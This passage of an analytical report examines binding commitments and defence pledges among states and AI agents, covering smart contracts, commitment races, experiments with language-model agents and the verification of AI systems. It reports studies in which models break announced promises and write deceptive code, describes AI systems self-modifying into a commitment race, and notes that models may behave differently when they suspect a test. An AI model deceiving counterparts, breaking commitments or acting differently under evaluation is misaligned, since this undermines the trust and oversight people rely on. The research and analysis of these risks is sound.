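The two-contract procedure is fast. Its number of steps grows roughly with the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number of endpoints, even if there are many other players without contracts. Prediction becomes much harder with more contracts or when players can't see each other's moves.

| Contracts | Can players see all earlier moves? | Difficulty of finding the outcome |
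|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Easy |
| Two | Yes | Easy |
| Three | Yes | Conjectured to be NP-complete |
| No limit | Yes | PSPACE-hard |
| One | No | NP-complete with three players |

An NP-complete problem has no efficient algorithm that works in every case unless P equals NP, which is an open question. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as difficult.

The number of possible contracts suggests why. Suppose three players each make one yes-or-no choice without seeing the others' choices. The last to commit has three possible contracts: rule out yes, rule out no, or leave both open. The second can pick any of these three options in response to each of the last player's contracts, so it has 3³, or 27, possible contracts. The first can do the same for each of the 81 combinations of the other two players' contracts, so it has 3⁸¹, or about 4 × 10³⁸.

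These results describe the worst case, and many real groups of contracts could be much easier to analyse. But publishing every contract doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out what they will do together. A government with ten allies might therefore prefer short, standard pledges to elaborate ones that depend on every other pledge. Wars also involve hidden moves, which can make even a single contract hard to analyse.

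### Commitment races

If the first to commit gets to choose the outcome, A and D both have a reason to hurry. Suppose each can commit without knowing whether the other already has. If A waits, D will make its pledge and A will get 30. If A commits to attack now, it gets 60 if it is first but only 20 if D has already made its pledge. So A should rush unless it thinks the chance that D is ahead is above 75%. D's pledge is worth 5 to D if D is first and −10 if A is, so D should rush only if it thinks the chance that A is ahead is below one-third. If both rush, they end up in a war neither wanted.

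Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could be especially prone to commitment races. The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, however the situation arose. These agents give in to credible threats, even from someone who created the danger on purpose. They also make threats when they expect others to give in. Each would benefit from learning more before it commits, but others may exploit the delay.

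Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly because each has adopted a different mathematical rule for dividing things fairly. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as an attack, and they are locked into all-out war. Two defence pledges could clash in the same way if they defined an unprovoked attack differently.

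One objection is that systems this intelligent would foresee such an obvious disaster. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before they have had time to think, when they may be less wise than they later become. Another objection is that people rarely make extreme threats or fight over them. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could commit itself just by changing its code, which a person usually can't do, and that reputation might restrain AI systems less. He doesn't claim in the post that disaster is likely, and he was unsure how serious the problem would be.

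Contracts that can check for earlier commitments would prevent some collisions. A could commit to attack only if D hadn't already made a pledge, and D could make its pledge only if A hadn't already committed. Whoever came second would then give way automatically. This would prevent the accidental war, but A and D would still race to commit first.

### Committing to a little at a time

The main reply to the problem is that an agent doesn't have to decide everything at once. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) describes two AI systems preparing to divide a resource. Before they bargain, each can accept some limits on its future behaviour while it continues to think and learn. It might commit never to take less than half, or let a successor trained on certain principles decide the rest. Bargaining begins only when each knows the complete program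 the other has chosen.

D could similarly deposit its bond early and settle the detailed definition of an attack later. But if D can revise its pledge after an attack, it will again compare −10 with 0 and stay out. The contract could instead allow changes only in peacetime and after a long notice period. A might then wait until the notice period ends to attack, but V would have time to find another defender.

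In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can also refuse to learn what the other has committed to. If D can't read A's contract, A has less reason to threaten D, because the threat can't change D's decision. If D makes its pledge anyway, A would have been better off keeping the peace. DiGiovanni notes that refusing to look is risky because the other side might do the same.

Partial commitments make it less urgent to settle every detail, but they can also clash. If A has committed to accept no less than 50 and V to concede no more than 40, they can't reach a deal by thinking further unless one of them can change its limit. The model also leaves out much of D's problem. It has two agents and no third party, and it assumes that commitments are fully credible and neither side has private information.

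A less drastic penalty for disagreement would also help. A reader commenting on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that two agents who both demand 51% should destroy a little of each other's share instead of fighting. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If they start with 50% each, both end up with 47%. This wastes 6% of the resource, much less than a war would. Each still has a reason not to demand too much, because a larger demand gains nothing against an opponent who uses this rule.

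### How firm a blockchain's commitments are

On a real blockchain, users can pay to influence the order of commitments. Whoever assembles a block of transactions decides which to include and in what order. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, explain that users attach tips to their transactions, which creates a kind of auction for space. In the running example, going first is worth 30 to A but only 5 to D, so A would outbid D. But V would gain 50 if D went first, so V could pay to have D's pledge placed ahead of A's threat.

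Sun and colleagues describe how the assemblers can also make a profit by reading pending transactions, simulating the results and inserting their own transactions just before or after someone else's. An assembler working for A could see D's pledge before it took effect and put A's threat ahead of it. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to try to disrupt the network so that rival commitments don't arrive.

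Some of the cleverer attacks remain theoretical. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, show how one assembler could charge users a monopoly price by threatening to undercut any competitor that charged less than the maximum. They thought this wasn't yet feasible, partly because most blockchains' instruction sets are too limited. For the same reason, A might struggle to write a contract that responds to everything D's contract could do, although demanding one exact text would be simpler.

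Errors in the code are a more familiar danger. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took cryptocurrency then worth about $60 million. Ethereum's community changed the network's code to undo the theft. Some users rejected the change, and the network split in two.

The attacker's contract calls had followed the code, yet enough people agreed to override the result. They might do the same for a government that was about to lose a huge bond. If D thinks there is a 30% chance that the network will return its money, its expected loss on a bond of 40 is only 28. D would then stay out for a bribe of 18, leaving A with 42. To deter A, the bond would have to exceed about 57.

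According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, contract commitments are as strong as the cryptography that secures the network. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company, independently, to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves. They don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public.

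The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and their statement doesn't mention blockchains. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

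A defence pledge may have to last for decades, so its cryptography will probably need replacing. If nobody can change the contract, D has to rely on the network to replace the cryptography. If D or someone else can update the contract, A has to consider whether they might also use that power to release the bond.

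## Experiments in which AI agents make binding agreements

The theory of program games and smart contracts assumes that players can read a commitment and work out the best reply to it. Since 2020 researchers have tested what AI agents do when they can bind themselves, first with agents that learned by trial and error and then with language models. Nearly all these agents committed to exchanges, which is easier than what D has to do because each side of an exchange gets something back.

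### Learning agents that couldn't form alliances without contracts

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play a three-player game called Gifting. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts by acting at random and gradually repeats whatever earns it more reward. Each player starts the game with five chips of its own colour, and on its turn it must give one of them to another player or throw it away. When all players have used up their own chips, the player holding the most chips, regardless of colour, wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

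If all three players throw their chips away, they tie at zero and get a third each. Two players who give their chips to each other get half each and leave the third with nothing. But either of them would do even better by accepting the other's chips and giving none back. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, a Prisoner's Dilemma-type conflict between two players who are also competing against a third. They found such a dilemma in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated simple three-player games.

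The agents soon learned to throw everything away. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied the first player's moves, the first player learned to give it chips. So the agents could learn to work with a reliable partner, but two agents that were both learning never became reliable partners.

The researchers then added contracts. At each step, every player could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two players' offers matched, the game removed all their other moves, so both had to do what they had promised. Two agents that could sign contracts, playing against one that could not, learned to exchange chips and each took half the prize. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair.

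In a second version, agents could break the contracts they signed. They had six steps to carry out the promised action and lost 1 if they didn't, as much as the whole prize. This was much harder to learn, because agents that still acted mostly at random broke their contracts, were penalized, and learned never to sign before they could learn to keep a contract. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues forced the agents, during training only, to offer a randomly chosen contract at least half the time. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away and later discovered the ones that exchanged them. They gave fewer chips than in the fully binding version, probably because partners still sometimes broke their contracts.

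Neither version could express a defence pledge, because a contract fixed one action for each of two partners and couldn't depend on what the third player did. The alliances were also aimed at the third player, who ended up with nothing, so they would have been more likely to harm V than to help it.

### Language models that read and write programs

Code can express the condition that these contracts lacked, but the other side must be able to understand it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested language models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in every one of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% after the researchers replaced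 every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was evidently following the code's logic. Mistral Small, a weaker model, improved from 40% to 80% when told to reason step by step. Models were less accurate on programs that used random numbers.

In the running example, suppose A relies on a reader that is right 88% of the time whatever D's program does, and the reader reports that D would intervene. A's probability that D would intervene then reaches 0.75 only if it was at least 0.29 before the report. At 84% accuracy, it would have to start at about 0.36. Today's models would probably score higher than o4-mini, but the test was easier than A's task in one respect. Its programs weren't written to mislead anyone, whereas D has an incentive to make A think its program would intervene even if it wouldn't.

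Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After every ten-move match, the agents saw the code their opponent had just used and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

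The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code and were the only type that often wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two types but spent much of their effort on defensive code, which kept the losses moderate. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its initial mix of types. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

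The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the agents could adapt to what had already happened. D can't count on A learning this way, because A may only need to attack once. The agents could also rewrite their programs after ten moves, so their commitments were short. With only two players, neither had a third party to defend.

### Mediators and contracts

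An agent can bind itself through a contract or by delegating its decision to a mediator. A mediator is a third party that acts for everyone who has delegated to it, following a plan that all the players can read. Its choice can depend on who has delegated. A contract leaves each player to make its own decision but changes the payoffs, usually through payments between the players.

In the example of D and E, who must decide at the same time whether to send troops to V, a mediator could send both contingents if both defenders delegate and none if only one does. Delegating then never leaves a defender worse off than deciding for itself, and if both delegate, each gets 2 instead of 0. With a contract, each defender could instead promise to pay the other 2 if it sends no troops itself. A defender that stays at home while the other sends troops would then get 3 and pay 2, leaving it with 1, less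 than the 2 it would get by sending troops.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with two that rely on memory. In one, the same players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the other, players change partners every round but can look up a new partner's record. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told the models to maximise their own points and had them play every combination of opponents in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

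In the mediator and contract experiments, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, all the agents voted on the proposals, and they played under the winner. In the table, 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Method | Average score | Score after selection |
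|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of past partners too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any of these methods, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. In theory, all the methods can support full cooperation except the simpler form of reputation, which has a weaker guarantee, so the large differences come from how well the models used them. Binding methods did best in mixed groups. The results for reputation are discouraging if AI defenders are expected to keep their pledges out of concern for their good name, particularly because more information about past conduct made cooperation slightly rarer.

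The models were mostly competent at proposing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. The models had more trouble with mediators, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to one that would have benefited them. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegation as its best option, but it then chose at random to remain unpredictable.

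Some models also gained at others' expense. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, while Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to players that defect. The gap narrowed once selection made those players rarer.

None of these games had an attacker, and their rules would have to change before D could use them. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it, and A would reject one that made D's defence certain, since A prefers an undefended attack to peace. V and D would therefore need to be able to sign without A. The mediator would also need a different design, because in these games everyone chose at the same time and the mediator's actions depended only on who had delegated to it. To defend V, the mediator would have to take over D's decision before the crisis and keep it after the attack, when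 D would want it back.

### When one side needs the agreement more

*CoopEval* mostly used games in which the players start as equals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) looked at unequal partners. In its test, CT-Bench (July 2026), two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Entering a square costs a chip of its colour. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue ones, and each also gets two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points and 5 more for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

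On some boards, neither player can finish without the other's chips. On the asymmetric boards, only Red can finish alone. This makes Red somewhat like D, because it is secure itself and can give up points to rescue Blue. Red loses 5 points for each square it helps Blue cross, and that help may save Blue from scoring zero.

In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average, players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised, either because they refused or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The average is therefore a poor predictor of any one model's behavior, as it was for state alliances.

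The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- A coded trading contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, and the game made the payments automatically. A player without the chips to pay scored zero.
- A natural-language contract covered the same kind of promise, but it consisted of the negotiation itself. Another language model reread the conversation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.
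- A points contract committed the players to hand over up to 20 points when one of them reached the goal.

Coded trading contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish, so the players still had to trade during the game. Players with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many deals as those with coded contracts. They also cited the contract in 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts. V could similarly neglect its own defences because of a vague pledge that covered only some attacks.

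The asymmetric boards were the hardest, and without contracts no model found an outcome on them that left both players better off than if they hadn't interacted. Such outcomes should exist. For example, if Blue needs a single chip, it could promise Red 10 points for finishing, and Red would gain 5 overall by supplying the chip. Coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change Red's. Nearly half of these contracts on asymmetric boards had each player cover the same number of squares, even though Red didn't need Blue's help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't work out a favourable contract and a new route at the same time, so they defaulted to an even split.

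Under points contracts, by contrast, only one player was to receive anything from the other on 39% of the asymmetric boards. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers on these boards, it finished 7.4 points ahead on average. The models could thus exploit a stronger position when the contract was only about points, but rarely when they also had to plan a route.

CT-Bench comes closer to D's problem than the other experiments, because one player can bind itself to make a sacrifice for a weaker one. But the danger to the weaker player, Blue, is a shortage of chips, which can't be deterred. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board.

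### Promises that nothing enforces

Other experiments have found broken promises similar to those in CT-Bench. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models wrote down a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted, over ten rounds of six games. Where deception was most common, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already part of the private plan. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk, so the trusting models lost points from the first round to the last.

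*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also reports that leading models easily break public promises when they gain by it. The researchers assigned those promises, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. The board game Diplomacy is more directly comparable to alliances, since its players negotiate freely and then choose their armies' moves in secret. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises of language models playing France and found that they broke promises of support and promises about attacks most often. People may be no more reliable, since language models kept their deals more often than human players did in the conquest game of *Cooperate to Compete* (2026).

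An attacker would therefore have little reason to rely on an AI defender's word alone, and the defender's honesty in other situations would be weak evidence that it would keep its word. This strengthens the case for a pledge that the defender can't withdraw.

### Punishing on behalf of someone else

An agent that cared enough about attacks on others might intervene without any pledge. Economists study such intervention with third-party punishment games, in which an observer sees one player treat another unfairly and can pay to reduce the offender's earnings.

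In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran such a game 100 times with each of several models. GPT-4o punished the offender 98 times, and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, only 59 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash punished 100 times, and its reasoning version 81 times. This fits the running example, where D stays out after weighing the disadvantages. But the pattern isn't general, because DeepSeek's reasoning model punished 100 times and its ordinary one 95 times.

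*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated agents, based on four models, with 1,159 people. Participants saw someone divide 30 points with another player. They could reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up some of their own 10 points, up to 9 depending on the round. The models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to how many points this took. Their punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high however unfair the split became, whereas people punished more as the unfairness grew.

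A defender like this would be credible because it doesn't weigh what it would lose by fighting. It would also be dangerous, since it might respond to a minor border incident as it would to an invasion. Salami tactics would work less well against it, but D would end up in far more wars. The reasoning models in the study were closer to people in how much they considered their own losses, which would make them safer but less credible defenders.

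In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of agents punished selfish behaviour when others could see it, compared with 48.9% when nobody could. As in earlier studies with people, those later deciding whom to trust sent more money to agents that had punished. A defender might similarly intervene partly to make its next pledge more believable.

These games still don't test deterrence, because the observer doesn't announce beforehand whether it will punish the offender. The punishment also doesn't compensate the victim. The models tested are old, too. *CoopEval* found that newer models defect in one-off games with or without reasoning, and they might also be unwilling to pay to punish.

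### The experiment that is still missing

Several 2026 experiments include part of the problem a defender faces. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model reviews a conversation in which one AI agent insults another, then decides whether to intervene. GPT-5.5 intervened least often and Grok most often. In another part of the study, an agent working to a deadline can give up some of its time to help a struggling agent. The agents in both parts can protect or help others, but they make no commitment to do so.

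*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses language models to simulate a crisis in which the United States tries to coerce its allies over Greenland. Its theory predicts that resistance will collapse if too few allies take part. The allies' sense of fairness and reciprocity, rather than a binding pledge, is meant to keep them united.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In some of them, a leader who backed down risked losing allies, but the allies weren't players. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides found each other credible. No model gave way completely. If A behaved like this, raising its belief to 0.75 might not be enough to keep the peace. However, the study was small and each game had only two sides, so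 it can't show how a model would react to a third party's pledge.

No published experiment appears to have let an AI agent make a binding pledge to defend another at its own cost. The running example could be turned into such an experiment, with three language models playing A, V and D under the payoffs in the first table. The game would have four versions, in which D can make no pledge, can only announce one, can publish a program that the game then runs, or can deposit a bond. The researchers would record A's estimate of the probability that D will intervene, and then whether A attacks. They would need about 95 games in each version to distinguish an attack rate of 60% from one of 40% by the usual statistical standards.

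Some of the published programs should look like pledges but stay out of the conflict, to test whether A reads them. The payoffs should also vary. If A holds 40 instead of 30, a belief of 0.5 should be enough to deter it, and an A that behaves the same in both cases is probably reacting to the word "pledge" rather than the odds. The researchers would also have to stage some attacks themselves, because if the pledges worked, A would seldom attack, and there would be few chances to see whether a D that had only given its word would keep it.

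Later versions could let A commit first, add false alarms, or allow V to provoke A. They should also pair each model with both copies of itself and different models, because an attacker and a defender built by different companies may interpret the same promise differently.

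## Checking a real AI system's pledge: the proposal for verifiable restraint

Schwartz and Horowitz told their participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed Russia's automated threat, but a real attacker would have to check such a claim for itself. A country that promises restraint in how it uses AI also has to convince its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

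Patell and Guest are concerned with AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Such AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the owner could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They aren't sure this is possible, but a rival that feared the United States would gain such an advantage might start a war to prevent it. The United States would therefore benefit from making a promise of restraint believable.

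### How a state might show restraint

Patell and Guest model this as a game in which the rival must decide whether to fight before the advantage arrives. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if the United States later used its advantage against it. The rival should then fight if it thinks the chance of the United States doing so is above 20%. If the rival is certain that the United States will get the advantage, it has to be 80% sure of American restraint to choose not to fight. If it thinks the advantage is only 50% likely, 60% is enough. This is why Patell and Guest consider restraint much more feasible when rivals are unsure whether the advantage will arrive.

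The United States can't prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive government could always afford to match a restrained one. A restrained United States would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one that expected to gain 100 from domination would pay up to 120. A penalty for breaking the promise could work if it were at least as large as everything an aggressive government could gain. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be enough, since voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy and other countries might have lost the power to retaliate. The government's aims could also change once domination was within reach.

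They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the forbidden action extremely difficult or impossible. One approach uses the model specification, a developer's document setting out how an AI system should behave. The United States could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to it, and developers would train their systems to comply. Even a specification that was easy to get round would be some evidence of American intentions, especially if officials had to follow a public procedure to change it. In the most ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help threaten another country's survival, whoever gave the order.

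Nobody yet knows how to build this. Users often get AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. Rivals would also have to rule out a second powerful system in a secret data centre. Even a system that always refused might help invent a technology that the military could use without its help, or build a successor with no such restrictions. Each system could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the guarantee, but this would make it harder for developers to correct a system with badly chosen goals.

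Three more speculative mechanisms put the constraint elsewhere:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a country that AI had made far richer might not mind losing them.
- **Automatic degradation.** If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. A false alarm could be disastrous.
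- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to confirm that the lock was real, that it covered enough of the American arsenal and that nobody could trick it.

A defence pledge depends on solving three technical problems that Patell and Guest single out for further research: making AI systems follow their specifications reliably, verifying claims about them, and making them robust to deliberate deception.

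### From holding back to stepping in

An active shield is the closest of these mechanisms to a defence pledge, but it guarantees only that the system won't fire unless someone attacks. A shield that never fired would meet that guarantee without protecting V, so D must also guarantee that its system will intervene if someone attacks V. D still needs the guarantee of restraint, because the risk of a false entry also gives A less reason to keep the peace.

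D's task is easier in other ways. It has to show that one system will act, so a secret data centre elsewhere matters only if D could use it to override that system. The penalty for breaking the promise can also be much smaller. In the running example, any penalty above 10 makes D intervene if A offers no bribe, whereas the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint has to match the gains from dominating the world. Sunk costs can also prove that a defender is willing to fight, though they can't prove restraint.

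But a promise to act can fail in more ways than a promise of restraint. D breaks its promise if it unplugs its pledged system, whereas unplugging a system that has promised restraint leaves that system unable to threaten anyone.

A defence pledge also changes who has an incentive to deceive the system. Patell and Guest worry that the owner of an active shield would fake an attack in order to use the weapon, while its enemy would hide a real attack to keep the weapon locked. With a defence pledge, A and D could both want to hide the attack, because D would rather stay out once the war has started. Only V would then want the system to detect it. Patell and Guest suggest that jamming a signal may be easier than forging an authenticated message, which would be bad for V. They add that the reverse may be true of physical sensors such as radar, because a false signal may be easier to create than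 complete silence.

### Four things that A has to establish

To be deterred by D's system, A needs to believe all of the following:

1. The model that D has shown is the one that controls its response.
2. The model will order an intervention in a real crisis.
3. It will detect the attack and identify A as the aggressor.
4. D can't replace it or switch it off before it acts.

Suppose A is certain of the last point and 90% sure of each of the other three, given that the points before it hold. Its belief that D will intervene is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. This is below the threshold of 0.75, so A attacks despite its high confidence in each point. If A is also only 90% sure of the last point, its belief falls to about 0.66.

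| Points in doubt | Belief if A is 90% sure of each | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 93% |

Perfect evidence on one point may therefore not be enough. If D proved beyond doubt which model was running but left A 90% sure of the other three points, A would still attack.

This calculation could be too pessimistic. If A's doubts all come from a single suspicion, such as a 10% chance that the whole system is a fraud, its belief could be as high as 0.9. D's government might also choose to fight if the system failed. With three points in doubt, an 8% chance of this would raise A's belief to 0.75, and with four it would take a 27% chance. So a verified system would be most useful to a defender that A already considers fairly likely to fight.

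### What attestation, proofs and tests can show

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that isolates code and data even from the computer's operating system. The chip signs a report on the software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A could compare this report with the one it expects from D's pledged model. The strength of the evidence depends partly on how far A trusts the manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out.

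Ordinary attestation certifies what software is installed but not what the device computes afterwards. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a stronger version, proof of execution, in which the hardware monitors a computation and issues evidence only if nobody has tampered with it. Even then, A would learn that the approved model had run, but not whether it was willing or able to defend V. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI agents in general, verified hardware is insufficient without evidence of what the agent can do.

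Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to physical snooping. Rival states may not have a chip maker that they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes using a jointly trusted device to record all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Inspectors could later check the records against the owner's declarations. But the proposal doesn't address whether the declared work complies with an agreement, so A would still have to judge D's model.

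In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari rated attestation of running AI models as about two to three years from deployment. The necessary chips exist, but the big AI providers don't offer attestation with their models. A companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is more cautious and concludes that attestation on AI chips needs further research before governments can rely on it. D is a state, and Ansari finds none of the twenty surveyed mechanisms, including attestation, adequate when the AI system's operator is a highly capable state trying to cheat.

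Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip. D would publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights, and could later prove that a particular output came from that model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, released in November. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), from the same month, describes another and compares the two. The table also uses Pogorelec's estimate of FlashProve's overhead, from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

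| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | Every token of a reply |
| Cost compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the developers measured them against different ways of running a model. Ansari had judged in September that such proofs were too expensive for commercial use and roughly five to ten years away. But D would need to prove only a few decisions, and Sable can prove a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for about 6 cents, so the cost would hardly matter.

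The limits on what a proof covers are more serious. Both systems prove the output of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, so D would have to let the simplified version make the decisions for the proof to apply to them. Song's system checks the original model, but it checks only a sample of the computation and, at its default settings, can accept a result when just under half of the work is wrong.

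A proof also doesn't show that the input was true or that anyone obeyed the output. D could give its model a false report that the border was quiet and then prove, correctly, that the model's output was to stay out. The guarantee depends, too, on the security of the underlying cryptography.

To learn how the model behaves, A would have to test it on simulated attacks. If the model intervened in 11 out of 11 randomly chosen simulations, A could rule out a true rate below 75% with 95% confidence. Seven out of seven would rule out only rates below 65%. The calculation assumes the model treats a simulation like a real war, but models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens the evidence.

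| What A must establish | Attestation | Proof of computation | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model shown is the one running | Yes, if A trusts the chip maker | Yes, for each proved output | No |
| It will intervene in a crisis | No | No | Partly |
| It will detect the attack | No | No | Partly |
| D can't replace it | No | No | No |

The methods work better together. A could send D a simulated attack and demand proof that the pledged model produced the answer, so D couldn't use a different model that is more likely to defend the third party.

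No combination of the three solves the last problem. Regular attestation or proofs would reveal a replacement, but D has no reason to replace the system until A has attacked, when discovery would come too late to deter the attack. D could adapt the escrow idea by placing the controls in a country it can't overrule. It could also deposit a bond in a smart contract that destroys the money if proofs from the pledged model stop arriving. The contract could check the proofs itself, without relying on an outside source to report on the war, but D might keep the model running while ordering its army to ignore its output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Patell and Guest draw on, combines technical checks with ones that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. An officer who knew of a secret plan to override the system might provide better evidence than the chips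 could.

### Leskelä's survey of commitment methods

All these methods are meant to make one system's behaviour visible to another. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys a wider range of ways advanced AI systems might make commitments to each other.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Systems inspect each other's inner workings | Modern AI may be as opaque as a brain |
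| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether others are sincere | It could cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | Systems vouch for others that they understand well | Suitable links may not exist |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds to events | It can't handle complex conditions |
| Delegation | An agent with different goals acts for its owner | The agent may be just as opaque |
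| Reputation | Systems keep promises to protect future dealings | It fails when the stakes suddenly rise |

A network of trust could help if A doesn't trust D but both trust a neutral state, which could inspect D's system and report to A. But A would then also need to believe the neutral state, which adds another factor to the multiplication. With only two other doubtful points, and 90% confidence in each of the three, A's overall confidence would fall from 81% to 73%.

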